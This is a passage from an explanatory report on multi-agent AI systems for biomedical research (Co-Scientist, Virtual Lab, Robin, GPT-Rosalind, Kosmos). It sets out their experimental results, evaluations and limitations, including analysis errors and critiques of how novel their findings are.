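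Binimetinib was the most potent, halving growth in three of the four leukaemia cell lines (populations of cells grown for research) at doses as low as 2 nanomolar. TK6, a non-cancerous line of blood cells, needed a much higher dose. But binimetinib was already approved for melanoma, and in an earlier trial it had shown limited benefit as the only treatment for patients whose AML had returned or resisted other drugs. Co-Scientist suggested using it for newly diagnosed patients instead, which the cell experiments couldn't test.

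In a second round, the researchers asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML and gave it no expert feedback. Specialists again chose three candidates, one of which, KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells. According to Co-Scientist's output, scientists had already studied the drug's target in AML, though not with KIRA6. The system rated the novelty of its suggestion as moderate.

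| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 needed to halve growth (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Non-cancerous | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that the effective dose of KIRA6 was 18 times lower for KG-1a leukaemia cells than for the non-cancerous cells. But for two other leukaemia cell lines, HL-60 and MOLM-13, the effective dose was higher than for the non-cancerous cells, so KIRA6 looks promising for some leukaemias at most.

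The researchers also tested seven combinations of two or three drugs. In MOLM-13 cells, most combinations worked better than expected from the drugs' separate effects. In KG-1a cells, the results were mixed, and some drugs interfered with each other.

Repurposing is a fairly easy test of a system that generates hypotheses. The list of possible answers is finite, and the system can read what each drug does before making a suggestion. Gottweis and colleagues rate this task as the least complex of their three. They chose it partly because approved drugs have established safety records and could reach patients sooner. Three successes out of five is also hard to judge without knowing how many the specialists would have found on their own. The researchers describe the cell experiments as an initial check that can't replace tests in animals and patients.

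### Targets for liver fibrosis

The liver study is a harder test, and it compares Co-Scientist's choices with a scientist's. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how changes in the control of genes might contribute to fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein: histone deacetylases (HDACs), DNMT1 and BRD4. One of the scientists reviewed the literature and chose two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

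The researchers tested drugs against all five targets on miniature livers grown from human stem cells. They added a protein that triggers scarring and measured how much collagen-producing tissue formed. The HDAC drug, vorinostat, and all three BRD4 drugs blocked fibrosis without poisoning the cells. The DNMT1 drug didn't reduce fibrosis and was toxic. Neither drug for the scientist's targets worked.

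Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked, and neither of the scientist's two did. This is encouraging, but it would often happen by chance. If exactly two of the five targets work and which two is random, both will be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. The comparison also involves only one scientist.

Co-Scientist also recommended measuring gene activity in individual cells and mapping which stretches of DNA were accessible, and the researchers did both. Vorinostat reversed 91% of the changes in DNA accessibility that the scarring protein caused. However, the miniature livers contain no immune cells, which play an important part in many liver diseases.

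The novelty of the vorinostat idea is debatable. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered the drug as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they also cite studies in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents. The December 2024 review *Histone Deacetylase (HDAC) Inhibitors as a Novel Therapeutic Option* describes a 2021 experiment in which vorinostat lowered the activity of collagen genes in human liver cells. It also covers two related drugs that reduced liver fibrosis in mice. Co-Scientist probably picked a promising lead from the existing literature, and Guan's study strengthened the case for it with human tissue.

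### The gene-transfer result

Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns how genes spread between bacteria. Some bacteria contain stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell, but to enter another bacterium it needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Closely related cf-PICIs occur in several bacterial species, which is puzzling because a phage tail usually fits only certain bacteria.

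José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had found the explanation but hadn't yet published it. The cf-PICIs can use tails from different phages, and each kind of tail lets them enter different bacteria. According to the college's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the group had been thinking about the topic for over ten years. When Google approached them, they gave the AI co-scientist a question they had already investigated, so they could compare its answer with their own.

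After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of different phages to widen their range of hosts. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system received only the research question, an introduction and a list of references. The group had kept its results secret because of a pending patent, so the answer couldn't have been in the model's training data.

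Co-Scientist could have read most of the pieces of the answer, though. The *New Scientist* article *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* points out that it received a 2023 paper by the same group that had already shown that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. At the time, the researchers believed that a cf-PICI could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have found the right answer because it did not apply the limit that the researchers had wrongly assumed.

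Penadés told *New Scientist* that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put the pieces together. He also said his team had tried other AI systems and none had found the answer, even though some had the paper that described it. This suggests that the task was harder than it looks in light of the 2023 paper. The trial is also the closest any of the laboratory studies comes to comparing Co-Scientist with other AI systems, but it was informal and had no matched budget, so the advantage could have come from the model, the search or the extra computing.

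Maria Liakata, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she wasn't surprised an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge. She called Google's study "more of a showcase paper". One success on a question whose answer the researchers already knew doesn't show how often the system would succeed on others. The system's two days are also comparable to only part of the group's years of research, which included the experiments that showed the explanation was right.

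Co-Scientist's answer to Imperial's question is therefore good evidence that the system can connect published findings that experts hadn't connected in print, and weaker evidence that it can discover a mechanism from little evidence. Its four other hypotheses may turn out to be a better test. Penadés said they also made sense, in comments quoted in the online discussion *sparks of original thought*. His group had never thought of one of them and has started to investigate it without knowing the answer in advance.

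## Planning experiments and interpreting their results

Co-Scientist produces a ranked list of hypotheses and suggests some experiments, but scientists still have to plan the experiments in detail, carry them out and interpret the data. Two other teams of agents take on more of this work. The Virtual Lab planned a protein-design project and wrote the code for it. Robin suggested experiments, analysed the data and used the results to choose the next drugs to test. People did the laboratory work in both projects.

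### Meetings in the Virtual Lab

Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford University and the research institute Biohub described their system in a 2024 preprint, *The Virtual Lab*, and *Nature* published the study in July 2025. The researchers wanted nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to new variants of SARS-CoV-2. Variants such as JN.1 and KP.3 have mutations that let them escape several existing antibodies.

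The researchers themselves set up only two agents, a principal investigator to lead the team and a critic to catch mistakes. They gave these agents the goal and had them create the others, according to IndiaAI's *Stanford researchers create virtual lab with AI scientists to automate scientific discovery*. The new members were an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist. All of them were OpenAI's GPT-4o with different instructions.

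The agents worked in team meetings and individual meetings. For a team meeting, a researcher supplied the agenda and the principal investigator opened the discussion. In each round, the specialists responded in turn, the critic pointed out weaknesses, and the principal investigator combined the answers and asked follow-up questions. After a set number of rounds, the principal investigator wrote a summary with a decision on each agenda item. The agents received this summary as context in later meetings. In an individual meeting, one agent worked on a single task, such as writing a program, and the critic could comment on each draft.

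Because the agents speak in turn, a team meeting adds viewpoints but saves no time. However, the researchers ran the same meeting several times in parallel and had an agent merge the results.

An early decision was to modify existing nanobodies instead of designing new ones from nothing, as the review *The impact of artificial intelligence on biomarker discovery* explains. The agents then built a pipeline from three existing programs:

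- ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, suggested mutations that were likely to leave a working protein.
- AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each mutated nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein.
- Rosetta estimated how strongly the two would hold together.

The pipeline started from four known nanobodies and produced 92 new versions. According to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built 'scientists' get the job*, the agents designed and built it in a few days. John Pak, whose laboratory at Biohub tested the designs, called the pipeline "quite creative" but also "very reasonable".

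Two of the 92 nanobodies bound better to JN.1 or KP.3 and still bound strongly to the original virus's spike protein. Others also bound to one or more versions of the spike, but the researchers singled out these two for further work. Binding is only a first requirement, because a nanobody can attach to the spike without stopping the virus from infecting cells.

People chose the goal, wrote the agendas, gave high-level feedback and did the laboratory experiments. They wrote only about 1% of the project's text, according to the commentary *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*. This percentage is a poor measure of their contribution, because agents write a great deal in meetings, while people can state the problem in one sentence and test 92 proteins without adding any text. The three programs also rely on years of human work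 on proteins. Measuring what the meetings added would require comparing the 92 designs with 92 made by a protein engineer, or a single agent, using the same programs.

### How Robin chooses an experiment

Robin's agents mostly pass reports from one to the next, whereas the Virtual Lab's agents discuss a plan. The scientist gives Robin the name of a disease, and Robin writes general questions about it. The literature agent, Crow, answers each question with a short summary of published research. Robin uses these summaries to propose ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. Crow then writes a report on each mechanism, describing an assay (a laboratory test) that could show whether a drug affects it in cells.

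A separate model, the judge, compares the reports two at a time, and the highest-ranked assay becomes the plan. Robin then chooses drugs in much the same way. It proposes 30 drugs, and the other literature agent, Falcon, writes a longer report on the strengths and weaknesses of each. The judge then ranks the drugs.

The ranking resembles Co-Scientist's tournament, but Robin calculates all the ratings together at the end instead of adjusting them after every match. It uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which gives each proposal $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

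$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

A drug with a strength of 3 should therefore beat a drug with a strength of 1 in three comparisons out of four. The software estimates the strengths that best fit all the results. Ten assays make only 45 pairs, so the judge compares every pair. Thirty drugs make 435, and it compares 300 of these, chosen at random.

Ghareeb and Chang checked the judge against human experts. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice as many as chance would give. Some agreement is to be expected, though, because the judge's instructions came from the experts' own comparisons, which another model had turned into a list of criteria. When given the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts, but this consistency doesn't show that its choices were correct.

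Robin originally had an agent that decided which tool to call next. The developers noticed that it almost always called the tools in the same order, so they replaced it with an ordinary program that runs the steps in that order, which made Robin a fixed sequence in the terms used earlier. A lead agent that always makes the same decision adds cost and a chance of error.

### From a disease to ripasudil

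Ghareeb and Chang tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments. The retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the light-sensitive cells of the eye, engulfs and digests the worn-out tips that the light-sensitive cells shed. This process, called phagocytosis, works less well with age, and worse still in people with the disease.

Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed looking for drugs that increase phagocytosis. For the assay, it suggested giving cells fluorescent fragments of light-sensitive cells and measuring how much the cells took in. The researchers used beads instead because they had some available. The beads glow only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has engulfed.

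In the first round, Crow went through about 400 more papers, and Robin produced its list of 30 drugs. The researchers tested the top five candidates, one of them a combination of two compounds. They exposed the cells to each candidate for an hour, added the beads and waited another three hours. Robin's analysis agent, Finch, found that a research compound called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. Phagocytosis nearly doubled, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article on the published version of the study. Y-27632 blocks rho kinase, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton.

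As a follow-up, Robin recommended measuring how Y-27632 changed gene activity in cells. The researchers did the experiment, and Finch found that the activity of a gene called *ABCA1* had tripled. The gene encodes a pump that removes fats from cells, and a related gene was already linked to macular degeneration. Ghareeb and Chang say more work is needed to find out whether the change is specific to Y-27632 or would happen with anything that increases phagocytosis.

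Robin used the first results to propose a second round of drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another rho-kinase blocker, which doctors in Japan already use as eye drops for glaucoma. In the published version, Finch calculated that ripasudil raised phagocytosis to 1.89 times the level in untreated cells, and a human analyst calculated 1.75 times.

Ripasudil outperformed Y-27632 in this round, which Ghareeb and Chang take as a sign that Robin improves its hypotheses by learning from experiments. But the cells received ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at only 20. The researchers used the highest suitable doses they found in the literature, and they accept that a proper comparison needs several doses and longer exposure. Both drugs block rho-kinase, and ripasudil is already approved for use in the eye, so moving to it was a sensible but small step.

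Robin's agents processed 551 papers in about 30 minutes, and its developers estimate that a person would need 540 hours, according to ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026). They estimate that all the intellectual work in one cycle takes people 872 to 937 hours and Robin less than two, as quoted in Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026) gives a figure of more than 300 hours for the work needed before an experiment can start.

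These savings depend on how a person would really do the same work. The reading estimate allows about an hour for each of the 551 papers, but an eye specialist would probably skim or skip most of them. The cells also needed a week to mature after filling the dish before each test could begin. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the whole project took two and a half months, from the idea for Robin to the submitted paper. A later section covers how far laboratory time limits the overall gain.

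### Why Finch analyses the same data several times

The bead experiment produced data from a flow cytometer, a machine that passes cells through a laser one at a time and records the light from each. Before comparing drugs, an analyst has to set boundaries, called gates, that exclude debris, clumps and dead cells. No single placement is correct, so two competent people can draw slightly different gates and get different results. Finch can also get different results when it analyzes the same data twice with the same instructions.

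Robin can therefore start ten separate Finch runs on one dataset. Each run writes and executes its own code in a notebook, which a scientist can read and rerun. A further analysis then combines the findings. For the gene-activity data, the combined result came from eight runs, and Ghareeb and Chang highlighted genes that more than half of those runs had identified as changed.

Suppose each of eight runs has a 20% chance of wrongly picking a particular gene, and the runs make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least five pick it is only about 1%. If a gene has changed and each run has an 80% chance of detecting the change, at least five will detect it 94% of the time. The runs can happen in parallel, so getting the better result uses about eight times as many tokens as a single run but takes little extra time.

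The calculation fails if the runs share a mistake. In the barley project, eight analyses of the mislabelled data would all have identified the same wrong gene. Repeating the analysis also can't replace repeating the experiment, because all the runs use the same cells from the same day.

Finch's analysis of ripasudil shows that an agent can correctly find that a drug works but overestimate how well. In the May 2025 preprint, Finch reported that the drug increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while the human analysis of the same data gave 1.75-fold. The only difference in method that Ghareeb and Chang describe is that the human analyst subtracted background light, but there was too little of it to explain the gap. Finch's figure in the *Nature* version, 1.89, is close to the human one. A reader who relied on Finch's main result in the preprint would have overestimated the effect about fourfold.

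Finch also relied heavily on expert instructions in its prompts, as Ghareeb and Chang acknowledge. For the flow cytometry data, its prompt specified the software for opening the files, the control sample for setting the gates and a suitable statistical test. It also included instructions to check the gates on two other controls and to process every file before stopping. On test questions, Finch scored 47.9% in biostatistics but only 15.3% in bioinformatics. According to ITIF, the developers attribute the difference to the longer chains of reasoning that bioinformatics needs. Current models would probably score higher.

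### What people did in the Robin project

Rodriques and colleagues write that people carried out the physical experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". The methods section of the preprint and later interviews give people a longer list of jobs. They:

- named the disease and wrote most of the agents' instructions;
- compared pairs of drug proposals, which shaped the judge's criteria;
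- chose how many drugs to test from the ranked list, and at what doses;
- replaced the material that Robin had suggested with beads;
- turned Robin's outline into a working protocol, grew the cells and ran the tests;
- sorted the raw genetic sequences and matched them to the human genome before Finch received them;
- told Finch what kind of analysis to do, and how;
- repeated the main analyses as a check;
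- tidied the graphs and wrote the paper;
- decided when a candidate was good enough to stop.

Several of these are intellectual decisions. The switch to beads, for instance, changed what the experiment measured. Robin chose the mechanism, the type of assay, the candidate drugs and the follow-up experiment, which is a substantial part of the thinking in a project but not all of it.

The preprint also doesn't show which parts of Robin mattered. Ghareeb and Chang didn't test whether it would propose different drugs without Falcon's reports, without the judge, or with one Finch run instead of ten. They didn't give the same task to a single agent either. With the same search tools, that agent might have found rho-kinase blockers too, especially since one paper Robin read had already shown that the rho-kinase blocker Y-27632 helps weak retinal cells engulf more material.

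### Is the treatment new, and does it work?

The complaint about novelty is mainly that that paper already existed. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Tran in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that anyone in the field would have recognised the idea as a meaningful hypothesis. Other scientists pointed to earlier work that had proposed rho-kinase blockers for macular degeneration. According to Clinical Laboratory International, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine commented in *Nature* that the successful hypotheses from both Robin and Co-Scientist mostly recombine known facts.

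FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed these drugs for the dry form of the disease. Earlier proposals concerned the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow, and other retinal diseases. FutureHouse also said its scientists would have struggled to reach the idea without the agents. Andrew White, a co-founder, was pleased that people found the idea obvious in retrospect, because it meant they believed it. The team conceded that ripasudil was not a bold leap like those AI has made in Go.

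Robin's suggestions for ten other diseases, which Ghareeb and Chang list in a supplement, support the critics. Robin's instructions were to suggest compounds that nobody had tested for the disease, but its glaucoma list includes ripasudil, which was already in use for glaucoma, and netarsudil, which US regulators approved for it in 2017. The list for a fatty liver disease starts with resmetirom, approved for that disease in 2024. Robin evidently finds drugs that are likely to work, but it can't be relied on to leave out those already tested for the same disease.

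There is still little evidence that ripasudil would help patients. The preprint's tests used a laboratory line of retinal cells and beads made with *E. coli* bacteria instead of the fragments that these cells engulf in the eye. The tests lasted four hours, while the disease develops over years. The 2026 paper adds tests in cells derived more directly from human retinal tissue, which partly answers this objection. In the same update, Rodriques and colleagues highlight another of Robin's candidates, KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. They believe nobody had proposed that mechanism before. If this holds up, KL001 will be better evidence of Robin's originality than ripasudil. Nature Asia reports the developers as saying that both compounds would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

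### Protocols that look complete

Robin outlines experiments but doesn't give instructions precise enough to follow at the bench. Ghareeb and Chang list this among its limitations and plan to fix it. Other systems write full protocols. In July 2026 the biomedical agent Biomni planned an experiment to insert a short piece of DNA into a ring-shaped DNA molecule, from designing the piece to checking that it had gone in. Zhang (2026) reports the test in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, along with a warning from Ross King, a computational biologist at the University of Cambridge, that protocols written by AI look complete but are often unreliable. King compares using one to making a soufflé from a recipe without experience.

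The best measurement of the problem comes from the laboratory-software company Benchling. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) examined how scientists had changed 96 published protocols for their own experiments, and turned the differences into 149 tasks, each with a list of points that a good answer should cover. The points often concern later steps, because a change early in a protocol can spoil a later step. At least two scientists with doctorates reviewed every task.

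The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models did fairly well at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion, but worse when they needed a practised sense of which approach would probably work best. Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks and didn't measure how human experts would score, so 59.2% could be closer to a good scientist's score than it sounds. The models also couldn't ask about the available equipment, as a colleague would. Stronger models have come out since the test in August.

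Sivakumar and colleagues didn't test teams of agents, but they did let each model try every task ten times. Taking the best of Claude's ten answers to each task would raise its score to about 75%. A team could easily write ten protocols in parallel, but to get the full gain it would need a verifier that always recognised the best one. The study scored answers against a list of correct points, which no real laboratory has.

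*PRISM* (2026) tested protocols that five models from 2025 wrote for a liquid-handling robot and found missing and unnecessary steps. Several models also gave the wrong number of heating and cooling stages. A program can check for mistakes like these before the experiment starts. Advice that no one wrote down is much harder to check for, such as how cells should look before they are ready to use.

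A randomised trial with 153 beginners suggests how much that unwritten knowledge matters. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave half of them leading AI models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the others had completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI group tended to get further through the individual steps. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. The trial tested beginners with older models, so it is weaker evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a protocol from a current system.

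LabOS, from researchers at Stanford and Princeton, lets a team of AI agents watch an experiment through smart glasses worn by the person at the bench. The agents can offer guidance and warn the experimenter when a step departs from the plan, but the experimenter stays in control.

Another approach is to replace the experimenter with machines. R&D World describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments on making protein outside living cells, and an automated laboratory run by the company Ginkgo carried them out. This removes the problem of hand skill, but people still shaped the outcome. The biggest improvement came when the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer and data-analysis tools. At the same stage, Ginkgo's staff switched to a better DNA template and improved the cell extract, so it is unclear how much of the gain was due to GPT-5. GPT-5 could also read a preprint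 from the laboratory whose record it was trying to beat, and that laboratory's leader, Michael Jewett, called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his own.

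## Splitting data analysis and reading among many agents

Robin's analysis agent, Finch, worked on one experiment at a time. Some experiments produce thousands of results, and each result needs its own analysis and reading. A team can divide such a dataset by item, with each agent working out what changed in one item, reading the relevant papers and writing a report. A program or a lead agent then merges the reports.

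### A mouse-brain atlas and 1,946 agents

In October 2026 OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research used this approach on an atlas of the mouse brain. The atlas, described by Shi, Korshunova and colleagues (2026) in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*, records how brain cells change after the loss of each of 1,947 genes linked to disease. The researchers disrupted the genes with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, and measured gene activity inside single cell nuclei, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) explains. The atlas covers more than 7.7 million cells, roughly 4,000 per gene, and the effect of losing a gene often differs between cell types.

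A team of 1,946 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind model, interpreted these results and merged their findings in 32 minutes. If every agent had worked for the full 32 minutes, their combined working time would be about 1,040 hours, or 43 days for one agent working without a break. The true total is probably lower, since merging took some of the time and some agents must have finished early.

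The researchers estimate that a person going through the genes and papers one by one would need months to a year. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) points out that this is a projection from assumed reading times, and that nobody timed a human team on the same job. The total depends heavily on the assumed time per gene, since 1,947 genes take just under three months of full-time work at 15 minutes each and eleven months at an hour each. The estimate also compares nearly 2,000 agents with one person.

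Adding agents can't make up for gaps in the data. The atlas used in OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* concentrates on neurons in adolescent mice, though the piece opens by asking whether scientists could find new clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's in minutes. A commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab suggests studying Alzheimer's by extending the method to other cell types and to ageing.

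### From *Dctn1* to a proposed mechanism

One of the leads concerns the gene *Dctn1*, which encodes part of dynactin, a protein complex that helps carry cargo along tracks inside the cell. Mutations in the human version cause a rare inherited disease with symptoms like those of Parkinson's. Measurements in the atlas showed that genes for making cholesterol were more active in cells with a disrupted *Dctn1*.

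The next step was to connect the measurement with published biology. The researchers suggested that cholesterol transport may be linked to neurodegeneration, and said the link needs to be tested in experiments.

Textbook cell biology suggests how such a link could work. A cell senses its cholesterol level in one compartment and makes more when the level there falls. If the transport system breaks down, cholesterol could build up elsewhere in the cell while running low in that compartment, so the cell would switch on the genes for making more. But the same measurement would also fit a general stress response, or a cell that needs cholesterol to repair its membranes. A laboratory could distinguish between these explanations by locating the cholesterol in cells without *Dctn1* and testing whether restoring cholesterol transport returns the genes' activity to normal.

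### Merging the reports

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026) describes the merged product as a "reasoning atlas" that connects genes, cell responses, earlier research and possible mechanisms. The atlas should let a scientist start from a response, such as higher cholesterol production, and look up every gene whose loss causes it. An agent that had studied only one gene could not notice that another gene has the same effect.

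If each of the 1,946 agents wrote 500 words, the reports would come to about 1.75 million tokens, too many for a lead agent with a million-token window to read at once and merge. One solution is to have every agent fill in the same fields, such as the cell type, the direction of the change and the supporting papers, so that an ordinary program can combine the results.

Another option is to merge in stages, with 44 agents each summarising about 44 reports and a lead agent combining the summaries. The text fits easily into the agents' context windows, but this approach can lose the patterns that make merging worthwhile. Reports on two genes with the same unusual effect may go to different agents, and neither summary may mention the effect.

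Dividing the work also makes chance findings harder to recognise. Suppose the team ran one statistical test per gene and counted a result as real if it had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. Even if none of the 1,947 genes did anything, about 97 would appear to have an effect, and 97 agents would search for papers to explain those effects. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00003 here. An agent that sees only its own gene can't count the other agents' tests, so somebody has to set the threshold for the whole project.

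### The comparison with a single agent

The researchers also gave the work to a single agent, which cited 11 sources in the largest workload, while the team cited more than 700. A million-token context window holds about seventy full papers, so lack of space probably doesn't fully explain the difference. A single agent may stop searching once it has a plausible account, while each member of a team has to start its own search. The number of sources shows how widely the agents read, but it is weak evidence that each paper supports the sentence that cites it.

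Experts then compared 20 pairs of reports, one from the team and one from the single agent, without knowing which was which. They considered each report's novelty, evidence and priority for follow-up, and their own confidence in it. Of their 60 judgments, 45 favoured the team, 10 favoured the single agent and 5 were ties.

This is unlikely to be luck. Several judgments on the same pair aren't independent, but even if the experts had always agreed, leaving only 20 separate verdicts, a team with no real advantage would win 15 or more about 2% of the time. Specialists evidently found the team's reports more useful, but the result doesn't show that dividing the work is better than giving one agent the same amount of computing, because 1,946 agents can use far more tokens than one.

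It also doesn't show that the team's explanations are true. Experts can spot claims that contradict known biology, so their preference is probably some evidence of truth. But nobody yet knows why losing *Dctn1* raises cholesterol production, and a wrong explanation with many citations can look better than a correct one with few.

Only experiments can settle the matter. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a system can check large numbers of candidates at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. A team of agents that interprets 1,947 genes in half an hour therefore leaves scientists with a long list of possible experiments, and the list's usefulness depends on whether the best leads are near the top.

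### Alternating analysis and reading in Kosmos

The mouse-brain atlas is easy to divide among agents because the analysis of each gene makes sense on its own. In many other projects, the next question depends on the last answer. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for such projects from the company Edison Scientific, built partly by the developers of Robin.

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten parallel tasks, split between agents that analyse the data and agents that search the literature. It adds summaries of their results to a shared record, which Mitchener and colleagues call a world model, and uses that record to choose the next cycle's tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, it includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, producing 42,000 lines of code and covering 1,500 papers.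 At the end, Kosmos writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or the notebook containing the analysis.

In one run, the agents tried to find out why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region that Alzheimer's affects early, are more vulnerable to ageing than similar neurons elsewhere. They used gene-activity measurements from mice of different ages.

1. An analysis found that a gene called *Atp10a* was more active in the vulnerable neurons.
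2. A literature search found that the gene's protein moves fats between the two sides of the cell membrane, and that other researchers had linked it to neurodegenerative disease.
3. A further analysis showed that the gene's activity in these neurons fell with age.
4. Kosmos checked whether related genes made up for the loss, and found that nine of them had declined as well.
5. It proposed that a fat called phosphatidylserine therefore builds up on the outside of the neurons, where it acts as a signal for the brain's immune cells to engulf them.
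6. It looked at the immune cells in the same data and found that their genes for engulfing material had become more active.

Step 4 had to come after step 3, however much of the work was done in parallel. Kosmos runs about 20 cycles in 12 hours, so one cycle takes up to 36 minutes, slightly longer than the whole mouse-brain analysis. The longer run gives Kosmos time to follow up its own results.

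Mitchener and colleagues found the same changes, though smaller, in an independent set of mouse data. However, both datasets measure gene activity and don't show phosphatidylserine on a neuron's surface or an immune cell engulfing a neuron, so the proposed mechanism remains an interpretation.

### Six months of work in one run

Mitchener and colleagues say that a single run does about six months of a scientist's work. They base this on estimates from seven academic groups that had worked with them. When asked how long their own laboratories would have taken to produce the findings of a 20-cycle run, the groups gave an average of 6.14 months. They made these estimates after reading the findings, and none of them repeated the work to measure how long it took.

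A separate calculation assumes 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis. At those rates, the work in an average run would take a scientist 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis, or 4.1 months at 174 hours a month. Like the reading estimate for Robin, this assumes that a scientist would go through every paper.

The groups' estimates only about doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, so by this measure the first five cycles did about half of the work.

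The 12 hours also don't include the work people do before and after a run. Kosmos works best with clean, clearly labelled data, and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that experts need a lot of time to find the valuable discoveries in its reports. For a study of Alzheimer's proteins, they let Kosmos run for 35 cycles but preferred the narrative it had produced after eight. They rewrote the titles and summaries of those earlier discoveries, then had Kosmos produce the final report from them.

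### Accuracy by type of statement

To evaluate Kosmos, scientists checked 102 statements from three reports without seeing the original code or the cited papers. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | How the scientists checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | Did their own analysis of the same data |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | Looked for support in published papers |
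| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | Judged whether it followed from the results |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | |

The sample had only 19 interpretations, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The scientists were also told to assume that the results behind each interpretation were correct, so the 57.9% measures only the quality of the reasoning. If errors are independent, an interpretation based on one analysis and one claim from the literature will have the analysis, the claim and the reasoning all right about 41% of the time.

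A typical discovery in a Kosmos report contains 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of them will be wrong, and the reader doesn't know which ones.

Calculations are easier to get right than interpretations because the data and the method largely determine the answer, and a program often fails visibly when something is wrong. Several interpretations can fit the same numbers, and an agent that picks a bad one gets no error message.

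In one run, for example, Kosmos analyzed data from mice whose brains were protected from injury by a drop in body temperature. It calculated that polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one group of membrane fats in the cold mice and 30.0% in mice that researchers had kept warm. It concluded that the brain changes its membranes to keep them working in the cold. But the untreated control mice, which hadn't been cooled, were in between at 30.6% and didn't differ significantly from either group. The evaluator therefore rejected the interpretation but didn't dispute the numbers.

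Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically important ones. Their evaluators also noticed that it overstates its claims. Newer models may well interpret data better, but proposed mechanisms like the one for *Dctn1* are the type of statement on which Kosmos did worst.

### How a misread column spreads

Some data-handling mistakes make an analysis fail. In a study of heart fibrosis, Kosmos tried to merge tables that used the same column names for different things. This left lists of mismatched lengths which, together with other problems in the data, made the analysis fail. Kosmos then switched to another method. Its main analysis, which was separate, agreed with a human one on 31 of the 32 proteins it identified.

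Mistakes that don't stop the program are more dangerous. In the study of cold mice, an agent apparently mixed up the values for some of the animals. The code still ran and produced a very strong correlation between a group of fats and a molecule called carnosine. When an evaluator repeated the analysis with the right values, the correlation was weak and not significant.

In a system like Kosmos, later agents can build on such an error. The summary of the analysis enters the shared record as a finding, without the code that produced it. Agents in the next cycle then look for papers that explain the finding. A later agent uses the finding and those papers to propose a mechanism, which makes the original mistake appear supported by citations to real papers.

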